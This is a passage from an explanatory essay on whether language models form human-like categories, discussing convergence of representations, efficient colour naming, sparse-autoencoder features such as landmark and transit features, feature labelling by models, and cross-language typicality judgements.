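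This doesn't contradict Xu, Peng and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. A model can place orange between red and yellow and still be wrong about how much touch matters to people's idea of a flower.

Singh and Chopra cite a possible explanation by Karkada and colleagues (2026), who argue that regularities in how often words occur together are enough to produce such shapes. For example, texts about one month mention neighbouring months more often than distant ones, which could be enough to arrange the months in a ring. On this account, models learn perceptual geometry from text, although the text has this pattern because of how the world and human senses work.

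### Divisions that exist in the world

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world has divisions that a wide range of learners will discover, so people and machines should share many concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a conditional version in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe but may use different internal variables, and ask when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's.

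Their answer is that this is guaranteed if the variable is a "natural latent". Suppose that the observations are two photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the variable is the bridge's shape and colour. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Once one knows the shape and colour, neither photograph gives any further information about the other.
- Either photograph is enough to work out the shape and colour.

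Suppose a second agent explains the link between the photographs with some other variable V, so that the photographs are independent given V. The shape and colour can be worked out from either photograph alone. Two independent photographs can only agree on something every time if it doesn't vary, so V must fix the shape and colour. The second agent can therefore recover the first agent's concepts from its own, whatever those are.

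Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem still holds when its conditions are slightly violated, and that no weaker conditions would give the same guarantee. But the theorem doesn't establish how many of our categories are natural latents. Individual objects are good candidates, while "furniture" or "weed" may not qualify. The theorem also assumes that both agents predict the same observations, whereas a person sees the bridge and a language model learns about it mostly from text.

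Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a broader claim about neural networks. They hold that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. By a representation they mean a function f that turns each input into a list of numbers, and they compare two representations by which inputs each one treats as similar. In an idealised world, they show that certain learners will converge on this measure of similarity:

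f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

P(a) is how often a occurs, and P(a | b) is how often it occurs close to b. If fog appears in 2% of all scenes but in 20% of scenes with the bridge, the ratio P(a | b) / P(a) is 10, and its base-2 logarithm is 3.3. If fog and the bridge were unrelated, the ratio would be 1 and the logarithm 0.

The result carries over from photographs to text only if every event corresponds to exactly one observation in each, which makes the ratio the same in both. Real text doesn't meet this condition. People mention the bridge's fog and orange towers but hardly ever its grey road surface, so the road and the bridge appear together much more often in photographs than in prose. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of model share some structure, but objects that assuming one observation per event makes the agreement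 between text and images inevitable.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving the example of a total solar eclipse, which words may never fully convey. They suggest a weaker version of their hypothesis, in which two models match only as far as the information they share allows. They support this with their finding that language models matched vision models better when the captions were more detailed. The weaker version is more plausible, but both it and inheritance predict Xu, Peng and colleagues' results, so those results don't favor either explanation.

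The paper's best evidence for convergence concerns colour. The researchers arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, without using any words, and got roughly the same layout as from models that had learned from text. Both layouts resembled human perception. The layout from photographs can't have been inherited from writing, though people chose what to photograph.

### Whether models are converging

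Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision models on pictures and their captions. For each item, they found the nearest neighbours in each model and calculated the fraction the two models shared. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, which would mean fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is a strong match with some noise or a poor match.

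In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that some evidence for convergence is an artefact of model size. Several popular measures that compare whole representations give higher scores when models use more numbers to represent each input, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models provide more pairs of layers to compare, and so more chances of a high score.

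To correct for this, the three researchers repeatedly shuffled the items so that each picture went with the wrong caption, and recalculated the score each time. They counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded nearly all of the shuffled scores. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures of the whole representation. The representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far away those neighbours were.

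The nearest-neighbour measure needed less correction because two unrelated models share few neighbours by chance. The expected share is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items and k is the number of neighbours counted for each item. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, that is about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 is low but far above chance.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can remove a real trend. If so, whether whole representations converge is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures for neighbours and for whole representations differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret.

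Vision and language models may also agree only coarsely about which items are neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with millions of items instead of 1,024. When it counted only a small, fixed number of nearest neighbours, agreement between vision and language models fell, while agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable. Given a picture of a car, for example, a vision model may retrieve a car in the same pose, while a language model retrieves a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Agreement between vision and language models remained when the neighbours were the closest 1% of all items.

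In a set of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are about 1% of the set. Researchers who use small sets may therefore be finding that models agree on roughly what kind of thing an item is, but not on which items are most alike. That would still support the idea that models form human-like categories, since a category such as "car" is a broad grouping. But *Back into Plato's Cave* also found that recent language models no longer match vision models better as they improve, whereas the original hypothesis predicted that the match would keep getting closer.

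Similar designs could explain some of the agreement between language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using one of the measures of whole representations. Networks with random parameters scored 0.864 for similarity to each other, while trained ones scored only 0.612. The paper attributes the convergence that remains after training to shared design and shared statistics of language. Gröger and colleagues found this measure to be inflated, so the comparison would be more convincing with a corrected one. The paper's explanation also can't account for the agreement between text and vision models, which receive quite different inputs.

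Even real convergence wouldn't show that models represent the world as it is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues too quickly infer a single underlying reality from agreement between models. If every frog's brain responds to either a fly or a bee, the frogs agree perfectly, but that doesn't show which of the two they represent. The paper suggests looking at how models use their representations in particular tasks.

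### Efficient systems of colour names

The third explanation has its best evidence in colour naming. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, propose that languages compress what people perceive into words by minimising:

F = I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

Here I is mutual information, as in Yetman's account of representation. M is what the speaker has in mind, W is the word, and U is the actual colour. The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary, and I(W; U) is its accuracy, meaning how much a listener learns about the colour from the word. The number β sets the weight given to accuracy.

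For example, take four equally common shades in a row. A speaker who sees shade 1 is only 60% sure that it isn't shade 2, and the reverse, and has the same trouble with shades 3 and 4. With β at 2:

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One word for 1 and 2, another for 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| One word for 1 and 3, another for 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
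| Four words | 2 | 1.03 | −0.06 |

The best vocabulary groups neighbouring shades. A vocabulary that groups shades that aren't neighbours is just as complex but gives the listener almost no information, because the speaker can't reliably tell shade 1 from shade 2. Four words would be best only if β were above about 34.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found that colour vocabularies across languages come close to the lowest possible F, and that differences in β alone explain much of the variation between languages. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the idea to household containers and animals. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, lists similar findings for pronouns and for markers of tense and number.

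Imel and Zaslavsky tested whether language models have the same tendency. They first asked 39 models to name 330 standard colours in English. They gave each colour as three numbers for red, green and blue, or as an image if the model accepted images. Google's Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-trained version of Gemma 3 27B came close to English speakers, but many models did not, including the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Exposure to English text is therefore not enough for a model to name colours as English speakers do. In one model that the researchers followed through training, most of the improvement came during instruction training rather than the earlier and much longer stage of learning to predict text.

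A model that names colours well might just be repeating English. The second experiment therefore used invented words and followed a 2013 experiment in which people had learned a made-up colour vocabulary from each other. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned between 2 and 14 invented words, such as "tovo" and "feglu", to the 330 colours at random.
2. They showed a model a small sample of these pairs, describing each colour only as a set of numerical "features".
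3. The model labelled all 330 colours.
4. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round, and the process repeated.

The four models were Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their vocabularies approached the efficient limit within about four rounds and also became more like those of human languages. But only Gemini's covered the full human range, from simple to complex. The other three models moved towards simple vocabularies with few distinctions. With 14 words, most of the models switched to a simple vocabulary almost at once, perhaps because they had to learn from 84 examples in the prompt.

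This is the best evidence against pure inheritance, since no text could have taught a model the boundary between "tovo" and "feglu". However, the models may have recognised the numbers as colours and simply given the same word to colours they had learned were alike. To test this, Imel and Zaslavsky shifted each final vocabulary around the colour wheel, which keeps the categories compact but moves their boundaries. Gemini's vocabularies were significantly less efficient and less like human ones after the shift. The results for the other three models were less clear, so they may have done little more than group similar numbers.

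The drift towards simple vocabularies also fits a rival view, that learning makes vocabularies simpler but not more informative. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) attributes this argument to Carr and colleagues (2020). On this view, people keep useful distinctions because they have to make themselves understood. None of Imel and Zaslavsky's four models had to communicate with anyone, and all but Gemini lost distinctions. Nobody knows why Gemini was the exception. Its tendency towards efficient coding could come from its training text, its instruction training or its size. If it comes from the text, efficient coding is itself partly inherited from that text.

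Imel and Zaslavsky also tested Gemini on circles that vary in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Over the rounds, its four categories became more compact. They didn't run this test on other models or measure efficiency, so it is weak evidence that the result extends beyond colour.

### Whether predicting text recovers human concepts

A more theoretical argument starts from how models learn. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, assume that hidden variables z₁, z₂ and so on, such as topic, tense and sentiment, generate both a text x and its next token. They prove that under certain conditions, a model that predicts the next token perfectly will represent the text approximately as

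f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x), log p(z₂ | x), …] + b

where A is a fixed table of weights and b a fixed list of numbers. Each p is the probability of a variable's possible values given the text. If z₁ is which bridge the text is about, then the model's representation contains, mixed with much else, how likely each bridge is. If the theorem applied to real models, it would explain why directions for particular concepts exist at all.

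The theorem requires the next tokens to be varied enough, which is easy to accept. It also requires the text to determine nearly all the hidden variables, which is harder to accept because "the bridge was closed" doesn't reveal which bridge. Third, changing the next token must change the probabilities of the variables only a little. The theorem also concerns the representation at the end of the network, from which a model directly predicts the next token, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the middle.

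A bigger problem is that Liu and colleagues define a concept as a hidden variable whose values are "human-interpretable". Their theorem therefore assumes that human concepts generated the text, but its proof doesn't use this assumption. Suppose two variables generate texts about animals: whether the animal is a bird or a mammal, and whether it lives on land or in water. One could replace the second with a stranger variable that is "yes" for land birds and water mammals and "no" for the rest. Together with "bird or mammal", this variable contains exactly the same information as the original pair.

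The theorem's conditions concern all the hidden variables taken together, so if they hold for the ordinary pair, they also hold for the strange one. The theorem then implies that the model also represents "land bird or water mammal". Predicting text therefore can't by itself explain why a model would have our concepts rather than strange ones.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of concepts could produce the same representation. Their extraction method narrows the choice by assuming that few concepts are active at once, but this doesn't help here, since every animal has two active values whichever pair of variables is used. Their method did better than sparse autoencoders on tests with labelled human concepts. Such tests are useful for comparing methods, but because the labels are human concepts, a method scores well by finding those concepts.

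The argument also doesn't support any one of the three explanations over the others. The hidden variables could be ideas in writers' minds, in which case a model that recovers them has inherited those ideas, or they could be facts about bridges and animals, in which case the model has come to reflect the world.

### What each explanation says about the bridge

All three explanations can account for a Golden Gate Bridge feature. People write about the bridge often and under one name, so a model could learn the concept from text. The bridge is also a single solid object that looks much the same from day to day, which makes it a good candidate for a natural latent. Finally, the link between how often a concept appears and how likely it is to have an SAE feature suggests that the bridge comes up often enough for a separate representation to be efficient.

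Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, so its developers presumably trained it on pictures together with text, and it could have learned from captions which pictures go with the bridge's name. The feature's response to photographs is therefore not evidence for convergence. That evidence would have to come from models trained separately on text and on pictures, whose representations do match, but only coarsely.

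Cases where the explanations predict different categories would be more informative than the Golden Gate Bridge. For example, people write a great deal about the character of Scorpios, but people born in early November share no such character. A model that grouped descriptions of strangers by star sign would have inherited the category from text. Researchers could also look for two bird species that people call by one name but that differ in song and habitat. If a model separated them without being trained on any statement that they are different, it would have found a division that the people who wrote its training text had missed.

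## Whose categories the labels describe

A star sign is a category only because people use it as one, and the same is partly true of landmarks. The Golden Gate Bridge is a landmark because people photograph it, travel to see it and use it to stand for San Francisco. If nobody did, it would still be a steel bridge, but it wouldn't be a landmark. "Bird" doesn't depend on people in this way, since robins would have feathers even if nobody had ever seen one.

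A place can therefore become a landmark, or stop being one, without any physical change. The Eiffel Tower was built for a fair in 1889 with a twenty-year permit, and prominent artists protested against it. Parisians could have taken it down as an eyesore, but they came to treat it as the emblem of their city. To represent landmarks as landmarks, a model has to represent how people treat a place. It can do this without admiring the place itself, just as an anthropologist can know which hill a village considers sacred without worshipping there.

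### A list of famous places or a status

Templeton and colleagues describe one of their features as "monuments and popular tourist attractions". It responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa, the Golden Gate Bridge and the Sistine Chapel. People travel to see all four, but they have little in common as structures. The Tower of Pisa is a leaning bell tower, the Golden Gate Bridge is a working road bridge, and the chapel is famous mainly for its ceiling. A detector for a shape or a function would be unlikely to group them together.

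The grouping therefore has a social origin, but the feature could still be little more than a list of names that often appear together in guidebooks. It could also respond to talk of tourism, such as tickets and guided tours. Some invented passages would help to distinguish these possibilities:

| Passage | List of famous names | Talk of tourism | Landmark status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weight of the iron in the Eiffel Tower | Active | Inactive | Active, perhaps weakly |
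| Visitors queue for tickets to a boat trip | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Residents of an invented town meet under its crooked clock tower, draw it on everything and won't let the council pull it down | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Workers build the first level of the Eiffel Tower, which most Parisians expect to be temporary | Active | Inactive | Weak or inactive |

The clock tower is the most useful case because no list of famous places includes it. Researchers could also write a version in which the residents walk past the same tower without looking up, and a feature for the status should be less active on it. If the model uses the feature to represent the status, strengthening it in a story about an ordinary water tower should make the model predict postcards or a campaign to preserve the tower. If the feature represents a list of names instead, strengthening it would be more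 likely to make the model mention the Eiffel Tower.

The four places that Templeton and colleagues mention are all real and famous, so the feature could be responding to a list of particular places or to the status of being a monument that people travel to see. Angkor Wat has that status, and the feature did not respond to it in a later test, which counts slightly against the second reading. Four examples and one miss are very little evidence that the feature responds mainly to Western sights, although all four places are in Europe or the United States. Other features may also cover other places.

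### Wormholes and through-holes

Templeton and colleagues describe another feature as "transit infrastructure". It responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and also to wormholes, which are hypothetical shortcuts through space. It responds weakly to repair instructions that specify which through-holes to use for particular parts, although people would not call such holes transit infrastructure.

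The texts that activate the feature most strongly suggest a different category. One is about a train line that has to cross a particular bridge, and another is about the tunnel under the bay between Oakland and San Francisco. Both call the crossing a choke point. Others mention an aqueduct and the approaches to bridges and tunnels. These passages are mostly about ways of getting through or across an obstacle. A through-hole fits because it lets a bolt pass through a plate. A bus timetable doesn't fit, although it is part of a transit system. English has words for parts of the category, such as "crossing" and "passage", but no everyday word that covers a ferry, a wormhole and a hole in a metal plate.

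This reading is a guess. Characters in science fiction travel through wormholes, so wormholes may fit the original label. The response to through-holes is weak and could be noise, though Templeton and colleagues cite it as an example of weak activations that still relate to a feature's main meaning. To decide between the labels, researchers could test the feature on bus timetables, which fit only "transit infrastructure", and on drinking straws and doorways, which fit only "a way through".

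The existing label makes this question easy to miss, because someone who rates the repair instructions against "transit infrastructure" will give them a low score, which then counts as a lack of specificity in the feature. The same instructions would score well against "a way through or across an obstacle".

### How language models write the labels

People can't write labels for millions of features, so a language model usually writes them, as in the comparison of trained and random networks. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of such methods, describes a common way to score the labels. A second language model, the simulator, receives only the label and some new text, and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations.

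Researchers at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023 to describe single units of GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 units got a description that scored 0.8 or more. Others have since applied the method to SAE features.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) compared the labels OpenAI's o4-mini had written for features in Llama 3.1 8B with what those features did. One feature, labelled as mentions of coffee, was active on an English passage about coffee and on its German and Japanese translations. Strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But a feature from a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff" and so was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket"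 instead of "coffin".

Another label described exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but the feature was also active on photographic exposure. Suppressing it affected the model's output on both subjects. English uses "exposure" for both, whereas German has a separate word, "Belichtung", for the photographic kind. The feature may therefore correspond to an English word rather than to a kind of thing. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate what can go wrong, so the examples don't show how often labels are wrong.

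A wrong label can get a high score. Suppose a sample of 1,000 tokens contains "coffee" 100 times and "coffin" once, and the feature is equally active on all 101. A simulator that uses the label "coffee" will be wrong only on the "coffin" token, so the label will score 0.99. If the sample contained each word 50 times, the same label would score 0.69. Texts about coffee seldom mention coffins, so an ordinary sample may not reveal the mistake.

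Labels can also be too broad. *SAGE* (2025) presents a system that tests a proposed label on new sentences and revises it. One feature of the model Qwen3-4B was labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but it responded only to "can't", not to "won't" or "don't".

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

If a simulator correctly predicts a feature's activity from the words "tourist attractions", this shows that two language models have roughly the same boundary for the category. This is evidence of a human-like category only if the simulator's boundary also matches the one people use. The simulator is a language model too, so assuming this match takes for granted part of what the comparison should establish. Both models learned from similar text and can share a bias. For example, both might treat the places that English speakers write about as the standard tourist attractions.

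A labeller has to produce a short phrase that people can understand, so it will offer a familiar category even for a feature that doesn't fit one. Feldhus and Kopf also warn that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at finding patterns rather than a good description. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) objects that labelling produces a flat dictionary with little information about how the features are related. This omission is serious for landmarks, because what makes a place a landmark is largely its relations to visitors and to the city it represents.

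These objections apply less to comparisons between scores than to the scores themselves. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random SAE features and 100 random single units of Claude 3 Sonnet, then predict their activity from the descriptions. The predictions were significantly better for the features. Since Opus described both, its biases are less likely to explain the difference. This is good evidence that features are easier to describe than single units, but not that the features' boundaries match those of human categories.

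### Using people's annotations instead

Labels written by people would avoid the circularity. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* matched SAE features to human labels of photographs, then tested whether the matched features responded to the right attributes. It used vision models rather than language models, so the numbers don't carry over to Claude, but the method is relevant.

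The researchers used an image generator to change one attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, while keeping the bird and background the same. Their score was:

score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

Each change counts as 1 if the matched features switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 if nothing happens. Suppose the features for "spotted" switch on in 60 of 100 pairs and those for "plain" switch off in 50, with no changes in the wrong direction. The score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a possible 2. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this measure, but they scored nearly the same as trained ones on some older measures.

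With one type of SAE, larger dictionaries matched the bird annotations better, but their matched features responded much less to the edits. These features may have tracked something that usually accompanies a spotted breast, such as the species or the background. A feature can therefore match a human label well without representing what the label describes. A probe trained on the annotations matched them better than any of the SAEs did.

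When features are scored against human annotations, a feature that picks out a coherent group of birds gets no credit if nobody thought to annotate that group. A low score can therefore mean either that the feature is muddled or that its category is missing from the annotations.

### Categories without names

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* goes further and treats any set of examples that activates a unit as a concept. A unit that responds to tigers and cars then has a single concept, which looks like two only because people have no word for the combination. This is a useful reminder that the labels depend on human vocabulary, but the definition is too broad, because every unit would have a single concept no matter what activated it. A unit's response to both tigers and cars is not enough to show that the model treats them as alike.

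Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose stricter requirements in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They are interested in "xeno-representations", distinctions that a model uses but for which people have no adequate concept. A candidate must be an internal structure that can be identified in the same way across many contexts, and changing it must affect the model's computation or behaviour. Attempts to describe it in human terms must also remain weak or unstable.

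Pierucci and colleagues base part of their argument on counting possible distinctions. Three units that can each be on or off have 8 possible states, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to choose which states count as having some property. For ten units the number is 2¹⁰²⁴, far more than anyone could name. They accept that nearly all of these distinctions are arbitrary and that a trained model uses only a few. The argument therefore shows that alien concepts are possible, but not that any model has one.

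They also suggest that researchers nearly always find familiar concepts because those are the concepts they look for. Researchers often judge even SAE features, which they find without labels, by whether someone can name them. This is a good reason not to treat the published features as a fair sample, but it isn't evidence that other, unfamiliar features exist. Models trained on human writing should share many human categories anyway. Barez and colleagues agree that research has neglected concepts that are important to how a model works but don't fit human categories.

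The transit feature is at best a weak candidate. It may lack a name in English, but people can understand it from the description "a way through or across an obstacle". Lacking a word is different from lacking a concept, a distinction Pierucci and colleagues also make about human languages. Russian speakers must use separate words for light and dark blue, but English speakers, who can call both "blue", can also see the difference.

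Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machine concepts, partly because familiar labels encourage confirmation bias. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and his co-authors would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. "Landmark_M" would be a similarly cautious name for the monuments feature.

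The three researchers defend coining new words instead of using longer descriptions in existing ones. They argue that without a word like "house", people would find it hard to communicate and couldn't form combinations such as "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but someone still has to find out what "landmark_M" covers. The researchers cite an encouraging case from chess, in which four top grandmasters learned new concepts that other researchers had extracted from the program AlphaZero. People may therefore be able to learn even concepts that no person has yet.

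In a later experiment, a model supplied the words instead. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new token to Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained only its embedding. The training examples asked for "a ___ answer", with the new token in the blank, and then gave a one-sentence answer. After training, the token reliably produced very short answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, its suggestions included "lack".

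Hewitt and colleagues tested this by asking for "a lack answer". The average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 to 4. They call "lack" a "machine-only synonym" for brevity, since people don't use it that way. But a person given the same request might also guess that it meant a skimpy answer, so the result needs a comparison with people. The experiment also started from a human concept, short answers, so it is better evidence that models can give a familiar word an unfamiliar use than that they have categories people don't have.

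### Typical members in five languages

Human categories differ between languages and cultures. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, looked for such differences in the typicality judgements of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They used existing lists of members that people in the United States, France, Portugal, Germany and Spain had produced for eight categories: animals, clothes, fruits, musical instruments, professions, sports, vegetables and vehicles.

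The researchers wrote to the model in each country's language and told it to answer as a 35-year-old living there. It rated how typical each item was on a scale from 1 to 10, and they averaged ten ratings. The average rank correlation between the model's ratings and those of people from the same country was 0.74 for French, 0.69 for English, 0.46 for German, 0.44 for Spanish and 0.17 for Portuguese.

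The share of each language in the training data doesn't explain this order. Outside estimates for GPT-4o put English at 28% and French at 2.9%, about the same as Spanish. Differences in the human data may matter more. The Portuguese lists came from children, and the German ones from just 20 people, who had no time limit.

In every language except Portuguese, the model's ratings also correlated at more than 0.58 with the American lists. Its ratings therefore appear to fit Americans better than Germans or Spaniards, even when it answered as a German or a Spaniard. This could mean that American categories dominate, but the comparison is unreliable. Gupta and colleagues used all available items for comparisons within a language, but comparisons between languages used only items on all five lists, which left 6 to 15 per category. With six vehicles, swapping the first and last places in a ranking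 lowers its correlation with the original from 1 to −0.43. The model's answers in most languages also correlated at more than 0.52 with the French lists, so the pattern isn't purely American.

A different comparison asks how much the rankings change from one language to another. These are the median correlations between pairs of languages, for people and for the model:

| Category | People | GPT-4o-mini |
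|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Clothes | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Fruits | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Musical instruments | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Professions | −0.11 | 0.38 |
| Sports | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Vegetables | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Vehicles | 0.77 | 0.77 |

For fruits and musical instruments, the model's rankings vary much less between languages than people's do. The model may represent a typical fruit in roughly the same way in every language. But the researchers questioned the model in the same way each time, whereas the human studies used different methods and age groups, which would lower the agreement between people. For clothes and sports, the model's rankings vary more between languages than people's do, so a shared representation can't be the whole explanation.

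The model does seem to reflect some real differences. When speakers of two languages agreed more, the model's rankings in those languages also tended to agree more, with a correlation of 0.65 across the ten language pairs. But even agreement between people can be misleading. People on both sides of the Atlantic consider "football" a typical sport, but they use the word for different sports.

### Many languages, one boundary

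A feature can respond to text in many languages but follow the category boundaries of only one. The Golden Gate Bridge feature can't reveal this problem, because the bridge's Greek and English names refer to the same object. Words for kinds of things can have different boundaries in different languages. Russian, for example, has separate words for light and dark blue, so a feature that responds to "blue" and to both Russian words follows the English boundary. To represent the Russian boundary as well, the model would need something that separates the two shades. Researchers could test for this by describing shades from light to dark in both languages and checking whether any internal response changes more sharply at the Russian boundary when the text is in Russian.

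The same test is possible for landmarks. German has no exact equivalent of "landmark"; a "Wahrzeichen" is an emblem of a place, while a "Sehenswürdigkeit" is a sight worth seeing. A factory chimney can be a town's Wahrzeichen even if no tourist visits it, and a popular aquarium can be a Sehenswürdigkeit without standing for the town. The label "monuments and popular tourist attractions" is closer to the second word. If the feature responded to the aquarium but not the chimney in both German and English text, it would respond consistently across the two languages but miss the category that German speakers call Wahrzeichen. The Golden Gate Bridge is both an emblem and a sight, so the feature's response to it is consistent with either category.
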